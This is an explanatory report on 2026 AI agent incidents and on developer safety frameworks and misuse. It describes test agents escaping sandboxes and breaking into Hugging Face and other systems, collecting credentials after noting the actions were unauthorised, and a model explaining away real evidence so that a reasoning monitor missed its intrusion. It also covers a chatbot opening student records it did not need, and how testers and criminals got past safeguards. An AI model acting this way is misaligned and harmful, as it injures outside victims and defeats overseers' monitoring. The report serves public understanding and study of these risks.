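| Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 8 days | 1 day |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| Philadelphia police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days | 9 days |
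| Earliest of Anthropic's first three intrusions | April | 24 July | 12 to 16 weeks | 3 days |

The eight-day figure for Hugging Face is counted from the break-in. But OpenAI staff had first seen agents on the internet without permission in late May, nearly eight weeks before the company acted.

Operators noticed incidents within days when an alarm went off and people acted on it. The other incidents went unnoticed until someone searched old records, and most of those searches began because Hugging Face detected its intruders itself and disclosed the intrusion publicly. That disclosure led OpenAI to admit responsibility, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records. At least five other intrusions were discovered as a result. If the agents had chosen a victim with weaker security, all of these intrusions might still be unknown. This is a strong practical argument for prompt disclosure,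 because other organisations can learn from one report what to search for.

Even the short delays are long given how fast the systems work. An agent working at 10 to 100 times human speed, the range Amodei expects, would do 80 to 800 days of human work in the eight days OpenAI took. OpenAI's new 30-minute limit is much closer to what is needed, though it applies only after a monitor has raised an alert.

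### Rogue or merely persistent

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, disagreed with headlines saying that OpenAI's agents had gone rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. On this view, the agents cheated on a test, and the fault lay with whoever let them reach a live system. Eric Brandwine, an engineer at Amazon, similarly said in SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* that the incident had more to do with infrastructure and controls, which should sit outside the agent's reasoning.

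A good deal of evidence supports them. Every system was carrying out, however badly, a task someone had given it. In Anthropic's July cases and at AISI, the internet connection was already open. The tests also encouraged extreme behaviour. Of the tasks OpenAI's agents discussed on their message board, 93% came from the set that no model had ever solved, and in some of AISI's runs a badly set-up prompt led the agent to conclude that there was no legitimate solution. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its public chatbot, attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. In its four intrusions, Anthropic found no sign of coordination between agents, goals beyond the task or attempts to evade oversight.

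The other reading is that these agents were clumsy and a more capable system would do the same things well. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Its agents had no open connection to use, and they got out of an environment that the company had tested and believed to be sealed. Some noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, but carried on. Others gave up on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. This is close to what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, and nobody had told the agents to play a villain. A few agents read the message board, judged the activity unethical and declined to take part.

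Anthropic's change of mind also supports the second reading. In July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation. By September the company had concluded that it should not have relied on what Claude said it believed. The models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 case and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, similarly found that in simulated versions of the AISI test, Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Other developers' models behaved similarly,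 but to a lesser degree.

One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 intrusion because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. This was another case of a supervisor accepting a stronger system's account of its own work. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

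Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, and wrong if it meant that the model had malicious aims of its own. That distinction settles most of the argument about the word. Pessimists such as Russell never claimed that an AI would need malice to be dangerous, only that it would treat restrictions as obstacles to its task. Woodward may therefore be entirely right about the agents' motives, but that is not very reassuring.

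The two readings differ mostly in the remedies they suggest. Anthropic acknowledges that closing the internet connection would have prevented the intrusions it found in July, so the first reading is more useful for those cases. It is less adequate for Hugging Face, where a barrier existed but failed. An expert quoted by Scimex (2026), a science news service, said that "The AI went rogue" must not become a way for institutions to shift responsibility. That is right on either reading, because OpenAI's staff chose to let the run continue in June, whatever was driving the agents.

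The incidents were real, although the law firm Pinsent Masons says some commentators suspected a stunt to advertise powerful models. Hugging Face reported its break-in before it knew whose agents were responsible, and the Philadelphia police found the tip in their own records.

### What the cases cannot show

None of these systems was a superintelligence, and some were conspicuous. OpenAI's agents left each other notes in plain English and crashed a service with their own traffic. The incidents show that people can miss fairly conspicuous misbehaviour for weeks. A system that was trying to stay hidden would presumably go undetected for longer, but the incidents do not show how much longer. Once people responded, they regained control within hours or days, so the incidents also do not show that any of these agents could have kept control of what it had broken into.

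The cases also provide no general rate of misbehaviour. At AISI, Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. In Anthropic's first search, the figure was 6 runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The tasks, models and access were different, and applying either figure to ordinary use would be misleading. Most of the tests ran with safeguards off, which probably makes the behaviour look more common than it is in public chatbots.

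The count of incidents is also incomplete because it includes only what someone detected and then chose to disclose. Anthropic's first search missed a whole set of records, and several victims had noticed nothing, so they would have had nothing to report. Anna August, an AI auditor, writes in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September. The organisations in the table are there partly because they searched and published, and a developer that never looked would have a spotless record, so the table is a poor guide to who is most careless.

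Near misses leave even less trace than incidents. August describes a university that hired her to review a chatbot for students' questions about the academic calendar and similar matters. She found that the chatbot had started opening students' personal records, which it did not need for its answers, though it did nothing further with them. The university's engineers had already seen this in the access logs and fixed it like any other bug. They made no official record because no rule required one and it was nobody's job to keep track.

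Nobody at the university was hiding anything, and nobody was hurt, but another university using the same kind of chatbot could learn nothing from the episode. Neither could anyone trying to estimate how often agents exceed their permissions. August asks every client for its records of such events and says most have none. She wants independent audits that cover testing as well as released products, and a legal deadline for reporting incidents, though the deadline would have covered this case only if it applied to events that caused no harm.

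## Why competing developers may neglect their own safeguards

The university that hired August kept no record of its chatbot's behaviour because no rule required one. Companies that build frontier models do have rules for dangerous situations, but they wrote most of these rules themselves and can rewrite them. Rivals may also overtake any company that pauses to follow its own rules.

### How a safety framework works

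In a safety framework, a company defines a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would be dangerous, and tests each new model against it. The framework also sets out the safeguards that a model at that level needs, and gives someone the authority to hold the model back until those safeguards are in place.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It addresses severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model that can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets counts as High, and one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many of the best-defended systems without human help counts as Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a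 High model without adequate safeguards. A Critical model also needs adequate safeguards during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified them.

Suppose a new OpenAI model does well on automated hacking tests. Staff report the scores to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs slower tests, such as trials by expert hackers. The group also reviews the planned safeguards and makes a recommendation to the chief executive, who decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said this framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

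Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised in July, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI in a position to sabotage important systems, and for AI that automates research. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risks are acceptable.

### How each part can weaken

Thresholds are hard to define, and developers can easily change them. One way to cross Anthropic's research threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automation. In July Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Its reason, that a steady trend may continue, is sensible. But AI could then be doing most of the company's research without crossing this part of the threshold, as long as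 something else was slowing progress. Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Tests can miss some of a model's abilities. OpenAI treats every result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to use it. A model that recognises a test might also deliberately do badly. OpenAI releases models so often that it relies heavily on automated tests, and its advisory group can clear a model without looking further if its scores stay below a preset level. Anthropic says that once AI does much of the research, it may also produce much of the evidence about its own safety.

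Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sets a numerical threshold for acceptable risk. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Anthropic wants developers to make a "strong argument" for safety, while conceding that they may disagree about what counts as one. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, have a figure for the risk of damage to a reactor core. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the critic ailabwatch considered the 2025 version clearly better than the previous one but not much of a commitment, because it gives no level of assurance. A company can also relax its own standards. In May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders, arguing that the dangers at that level did not come mainly from employees stealing models. That argument may have been right, but Anthropic did not need outside approval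 to make the change.

The authority to stop development or deployment belongs mostly to people who are also responsible for the company's commercial success. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its safety advisory group for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. Anthropic's arrangement is somewhat stronger, because the Responsible Scaling Officer shares the decision. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must also approve if the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals' systems are dangerous anyway.

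OpenAI also has a clause that allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the facts, announce the change and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must remain more protective than the rival. If every developer followed this rule, none could be the first to lower its requirements, and standards would hold. But one developer that ignored the rule could lead all the others to lower theirs almost to its own level.

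### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's earlier policy specified the protections required at each level of capability and committed the company to pause if it could not provide them, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. In an explanation quoted by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

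Anthropic now distinguishes what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It still promises to delay a model that could automate AI research if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors are taking strong precautions. Otherwise it would "strongly consider" a pause.

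The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the policy change as a matter of trust because Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to proceed if that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change and was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, thinks making such specific commitments was a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Public goals may well get more work done inside a company, but they are much less useful to a rival deciding whether to slow down.

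### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, calculated how far competing teams would cut safety if each did what was best for itself. The model has five variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ.
- μ is the importance of skill compared with risk-taking. If μ is large, a team gains little by cutting precautions. If μ is 0.1, a team with no precautions always beats a fully careful one.
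- *s* is a team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity. At 0, a team does not mind who wins. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, where *s* is its level of safety, so precautions slow the team down. The team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

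Suppose two bitter rivals, with *e* = 1 and μ = 1, don't know how capable either team is. Both start at a safety level of *s* = 0.9, so each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety to 0.89, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point, a gain of about 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. It also runs a slightly higher risk in the half of cases it would have won anyway, a loss of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the other team makes the same cut. Both keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, at *s* = 0.5.

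Neither team can then do better by changing course alone, a situation called a Nash equilibrium. Whoever wins has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, so each team has only a 25% chance of building a successful AI, compared with 50% if both had stayed completely safe. When nobody knows any team's capability, the general formula is *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

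| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer in every case. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many others. With the importance of capability set at μ = 5 and enmity at *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

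The model's surprising result is that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know about capability. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader needs to take risks only when the runner-up is close, and it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*. A team with a big lead can therefore take more care. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead follows the same logic.

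### Whether one team's caution helps

The same model can test Anthropic's argument against pausing alone, although Armstrong and colleagues did not use it for this. In the case of the two bitter rivals who don't know how capable they are, suppose one commits to complete safety and the other believes it. The other team's best response is to set its own safety at about 0.82. It then wins two times out of three, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 12%. Even the cautious team does better than before, building a successful AI a third of the time instead of a quarter.

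If the rival does not believe in the danger and takes no precautions, it always beats a fully careful team, and disaster is certain. If the careful team cuts its own safety to one third of the full level, it wins some of the time, which lowers the chance of disaster to 93%.

Anthropic's reasoning applies to the second kind of rival. A promise to pause is valuable with the first kind because the rival can rely on it, and Anthropic gave up that benefit when it made its promise conditional. Developers probably face both kinds, so the argument for withdrawing the unconditional promise is weaker than Anthropic suggests, though not wrong.

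### What the model leaves out

The percentages should not be taken as forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications, such as equal enmity between all teams and perfectly clear information. Other assumptions matter more:

- **One winner.** Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster in the model. Several companies now have models of similar strength, and a company that is behind can still lose control of one.
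- **Safety is available at a price.** Any team in the model can be completely safe if it accepts a delay. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, even a patient winner could cause a disaster, so the model is too optimistic.
- **Precautions only slow a team down.** Customers also want reliable products, and an agent that breaks into another company can cost its developer weeks of work. This makes the model too pessimistic.
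- **Everyone fears disaster equally.** A developer who doubts the danger will cut more than the model predicts.
- **No outside authority.** The model has no regulator, court or binding agreement.

The result about information concerns knowledge of rivals' capabilities. Knowing about their precautions can have the opposite effect, as with the rival who believed the cautious team, so the result is not an argument against publishing safety practices or incidents.

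### OpenAI reaches its highest threshold

In December 2025 OpenAI was preparing for new models to reach the High level in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Eight months later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, was at the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, continued the work that did, and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent.

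Whether this followed the framework depends on how one reads it. The rule to halt development applies to a Critical model, and OpenAI had said only that it couldn't rule out that level. A cautious reader would treat a model that might be Critical as if it were. OpenAI could also argue that it had set stricter controls, which is the condition for continuing, but neither of its August announcements states that these controls meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had also promised in the framework to update it before any model reached this level. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, still described the revision as to come.

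By October, people outside the company were using GPT-6 Astra, as AFP reported in *‘Mixed feelings’* (October 2026). The threshold had therefore led to real precautions and some delay, but not a long halt.

### The Preparedness team and the three dismissals

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, and Engadget corrected its own story, saying that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team (*OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, 2026). Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report, and that both sides agree that separate senior researchers are responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Stan (2026)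 reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Jain's predecessor, Johannes Heidecke, left in July as the company merged safety with research.

Whether anyone sees all the evidence about a model and can act on it matters more than the dispute over the word "disbanded". Before the Hugging Face break-in, some OpenAI staff knew that agents were cooperating, but the people leading the response did not. Dividing the work by subject could make such gaps more likely. A single head of safety could close them, but only with enough time and authority. The reorganisation alone is not evidence that OpenAI cares less about safety.

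On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also says the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, the group it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Their letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

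Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this without knowing what the researchers shared, which the company has not disclosed. A company that holds dangerous models needs rules about confidential information, but it also relies on employees to speak up when something looks wrong, and outside investigators rely on them for candid answers. The three researchers fear that the company's communications about their dismissals have discouraged open disagreement. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is true, because colleagues who don't know exactly what the rules forbid will probably say less than the rules allow.

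### Models kept inside the company

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. These models are reportedly far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others thought training should stop. Staff were also debating whether to use future frontier models only internally.

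Keeping a model internal protects the public from users who would misuse it, but offers little protection against a model that escapes its developer. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Withholding a model also does not necessarily slow competition, because the company can still use it to write code and design the next one. The company keeps much of the competitive benefit while outsiders see less of the risk.

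Both frameworks cover some internal models. OpenAI includes internal agents that substantially advance the frontier, and requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly. A model that can do many days of work in one could do a lot of work in that time, and the 30 days begin only when Anthropic itself decides that the risks are significantly greater.

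Independent graders can compare companies, but they rely mainly on what those companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), in which outside experts graded eight developers, gave Anthropic and OpenAI the highest overall mark, a C+. No company got better than a D for its plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human ability. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, so its choice of criteria is open to dispute, and the grades predate the events of 2026. Still, the low marks are consistent with how little either framework specifies about its highest thresholds.

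### Restraint and its legal limits

Developers have also accepted delays that the race model would not predict. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and it says the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work monitored. Anthropic restricted its own testing, and both companies published detailed accounts of their failures, which gave critics and regulators plenty of evidence.

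Much of this followed public embarrassment. OpenAI had resumed testing after an internal alarm in early July, and slowed substantially only after the break-in became public. This suggests that exposure changes developers' incentives, an effect the model leaves out. The Astra announcement is better evidence of voluntary restraint, because OpenAI published it the day after reaching its conclusion and no victim had come forward. However, OpenAI was already under close scrutiny.

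Some executives have called for the whole industry to slow down. Armstrong and colleagues suggested agreements between teams as a way out of the race, and in the two-team example both teams gain if both are completely safe. But American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, because customers then tend to pay more for less. An agreement to slow AI development could look very similar, even if its purpose was safety.

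The Associated Press described such a case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). Chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had said safety work did not have to wait for one. Altman is right about work a company can do alone, such as monitoring its own agents, but before joining a pause, each company wants to know that the others will stop too.

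An antitrust exemption for safety talks would be risky because companies could use the talks to fix prices or shut out smaller rivals. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify which conversations are lawful, but it could not make a reluctant rival join a pause. A law requiring every developer to meet the same standard could, without any agreement between the companies.

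## How dangerous capabilities reach malicious users, and whether defenders can keep pace

Even if a law held every developer to the same precautions, malicious actors could use capable models without a developer's consent. They could misuse a public service, download an open-weight model, steal a closed model's parameters, train a weaker model to imitate a stronger one, or train a model from scratch. Almost anyone can try the first two. The others take the resources of a company, a state or a skilled criminal group, though training gets cheaper every year.

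### Misusing a public service

Developers try to prevent misuse by training models to refuse dangerous requests, using smaller AI systems called classifiers to screen requests and answers, and banning accounts. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that its testers could get past these safeguards on every system they tried, though the effort needed varied widely. For requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to get past the safeguards on one leading system and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

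A novice would take far longer than seven hours, so the time required is a useful barrier against most people, but a professional could spend a week on it. AISI also found that safeguards against biological requests were much stronger than those against most other requests. How well a model resisted attack had almost no correlation with its capability, and depended instead on how much work the developer had put into its defences.

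Attackers can also disguise who they are. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes resellers who use false accounts to sell access in countries Anthropic doesn't serve, and thieves who steal API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. A criminal with a stolen key uses the model at the customer's expense, and the traffic looks like the customer's own. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a platform that served dozens of life scientists, some of them at military institutions. The operator was back within days, and later used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. Users who can switch between similar models are limited only by the safeguards of the least protected one.

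Strong safeguards still limit what such users get. One researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, but had to use Anthropic's weakest models because classifiers guarded the better ones. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical. The classifiers did much less in two cases involving toxins and venoms, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons. The work in those cases could lead to a painkiller or a poison. Anthropic does not say that any of these scientists meant harm. It concluded that it can safely offer the strongest biological abilities only to people whose identity and institution it has checked.

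### Open-weight models and how far they trail

Closing a user's account does not stop them from using a model they have downloaded. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that developers cannot monitor or recall a model once they have published its parameters, and that users can often remove its trained refusals easily. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. The main safeguard is therefore the developer's decision whether to publish, and the time defenders have to prepare depends on how far open models trail closed ones.

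In July 2026 AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. One of its tests was a simulated company network, with no active defenders, that an expert would need about 20 hours to break into. The open model GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released less than seven months earlier. A long attempt cost about $85 with Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, which did less well. At $1.19 an attempt, an attacker could afford to try a great many targets.

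The latest measurement, from 16 October 2026, puts the lag in hacking at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. It appears in *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so their figures do not show that the gap has widened. Across abilities in general, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May.

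Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend a good deal on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers have not seen. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a public test of finding known software flaws, beating the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models of the time, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On Epoch AI's broader index, it was half a year behind. Half a year is probably the best single estimate of the lag in hacking ability, counted from the closed model's release. Defenders who get the closed model before its release have longer to prepare.

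An attacker also needs hardware. The largest open models require rented servers or expensive machines, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

### Stealing or imitating a closed model

A thief who copied the parameters of a closed model would get its capabilities without any lag and could use them without the developer's monitoring. Getting past the developer's security would probably take a state intelligence service, an insider or a very skilled gang. The size of the file offers little protection. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, and criminals described in Anthropic's report took more than that from one technology company. A developer can make theft harder by strictly limiting how much data may leave the machines that hold the parameters.

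Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. The criminal wanted access to the model, not necessarily a copy of it, so the failed attempts are weak evidence of how well the company's security would work against a government that wanted the model's parameters. Sophisticated insiders would be well placed to help such a government, and one of Anthropic's security standards no longer has to cover them.

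A developer can imitate a strong model by sending it a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers, which requires no break-in. Researchers call this distillation, and companies do it legitimately with their own models. Anthropic says that seven Chinese developers did it to Claude without permission. It says Alibaba ran by far the largest campaign, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At its peak, the campaign ran nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. A lone criminal lacks the staff and chips to train a model on so much material, but can use the imitator's model once it is published.

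The original model's safeguards do not carry over to the copy. Anthropic's research found that imitation can pass on dangerous skills even when the copied exchanges contain little about them. Developers try to detect the false accounts used for copying, and they hide or summarise the model's reasoning, which is the most valuable part to copy. These measures make copying harder but do not stop a determined company. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable, gave up because of its safeguards, and turned to another American company's top model.

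These counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. They also don't show how much of a model's ability came from imitation rather than other training. Axios reported, for example, that Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practice finding flaws in controlled environments.

### The falling cost of training

A group that trained its own model would need nobody's permission and face no safeguards except its own. The obstacle is the cost of training, which falls as developers find more efficient methods.

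Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability, *C*, and related it to training compute, *F*, by

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*.

Here *k* is how much capability rises with more compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. Comparing models of different sizes built to the same recipe gave an estimate of 0.168 for *k*. Among the best models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. If *C* stays the same while *b* rises by 0.297, log *F* can fall by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77. The compute needed therefore falls by a factor of e^1.77, or roughly 6, every year.

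The next table applies this to a capability that now takes 10^26 operations. The costs assume that a chip does 4×10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. These are round numbers for illustration, and the costs exclude staff, data and failed attempts.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Cost of renting chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $139 million |
| 1 | 1.7×10^25 | $23 million |
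| 2 | 2.8×10^24 | $3.9 million |
| 3 | 4.6×10^23 | $640,000 |

In three years, the cost falls from an amount only a large company or a state can pay to one a successful gang could afford. The criminal who targeted the AI companies had earlier sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data stolen from one victim.

The starting figure is realistic. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for any plan to slow the spread of AI by monitoring large computing clusters. Such low figures also make compute a less reliable sign of danger for lawmakers to use.

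The yearly factor of 6 is much less certain. Ho and colleagues give a range from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50, largely because they estimated *k* from only three families of models. After three years at a factor of 50, the capability would need 8×10^20 operations. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute and found a factor of 16 or 60, depending on how it averaged the results. Its author expected about 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

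It is also unclear whether small developers benefit as much as large ones from more efficient algorithms. Ho and colleagues assumed that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale, because they had too little data to test this. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scales they could account for less than a hundredfold gain. They found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 8 times less compute than an older design to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the more general point that better algorithms may be of little use to anyone who lacks the compute to exploit them.

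If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the figures in the later rows of the table are too low, and a gang with $640,000 could not reproduce today's frontier in three years. But their experiments used very small models, and they had to extrapolate to the scales that matter. The dispute matters less to criminals than to governments, because criminals seldom have reason to train a model when a company is giving one away. Cheaper training mainly increases the number of companies and states that could build a dangerous model, and criminals could get one if any of them published it.

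### What criminals and states have done

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that criminals had moved from asking AI for advice about attacks to having it carry them out. According to Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime*, one of them had used Anthropic's coding agent to extort at least 17 organisations, including some in healthcare and the emergency services, and some demands reached six figures. That November Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group that used AI to run attacks largely autonomously. By September 2026 it had seen the same approach in every class of attacker it investigated. The table lists some of the cases in Anthropic's September report.

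| Who | Scale | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-linked espionage group | More than 20 organisations targeted, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Ran much of the operation, and rebuilt the group's malware whenever security software detected it |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminal group | In one breach, data from about 200 customers of a software company | Nearly all of the work in that breach |
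| Chinese-speaking espionage group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted | Searched for unknown flaws around the clock, with more than a dozen possible finds in a month |
| One French-speaking political activist | About 140,000 records in one theft, including people's political opinions | Helped write attack tools and manage the agents that used them |
| Chinese dating-app company | At least 25,000 people deceived in two weeks | Played more than 4,700 invented people |

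People still chose the targets and looked through what the agents had stolen. AI mostly replaced the skilled staff who did the work in between, so one activist could run a campaign that would recently have taken a team. Attacks also became faster, with one intruder going from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

A researcher in China whom Anthropic links to the country's armed forces used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences, and changed the software's default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

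Apart from one case of imitation, the misuse involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable and Mythos. This is some evidence that stricter safeguards and restricted access work, and that attackers can do a lot of damage without a frontier model.

The cases are a poor guide to how common misuse is, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones. The law firm Mishcon de Reya summarises broader figures from Anthropic's first year of threat reports. Of 832 accounts, 67.3% had used AI to write malware, and 6.5% had used it to move around inside a network they had already broken into. The firm adds that Anthropic sees only the use of its own models, and that sophisticated attackers may prefer open models for that reason. There is also no comparison group, and thieves were stealing customer databases long before they had AI agents, so it is hard to say how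 many of these crimes AI caused and how many it only made quicker.

### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can give trusted organisations early access to a new model so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between learning of a dangerous ability and seeing it widely used for malicious purposes.

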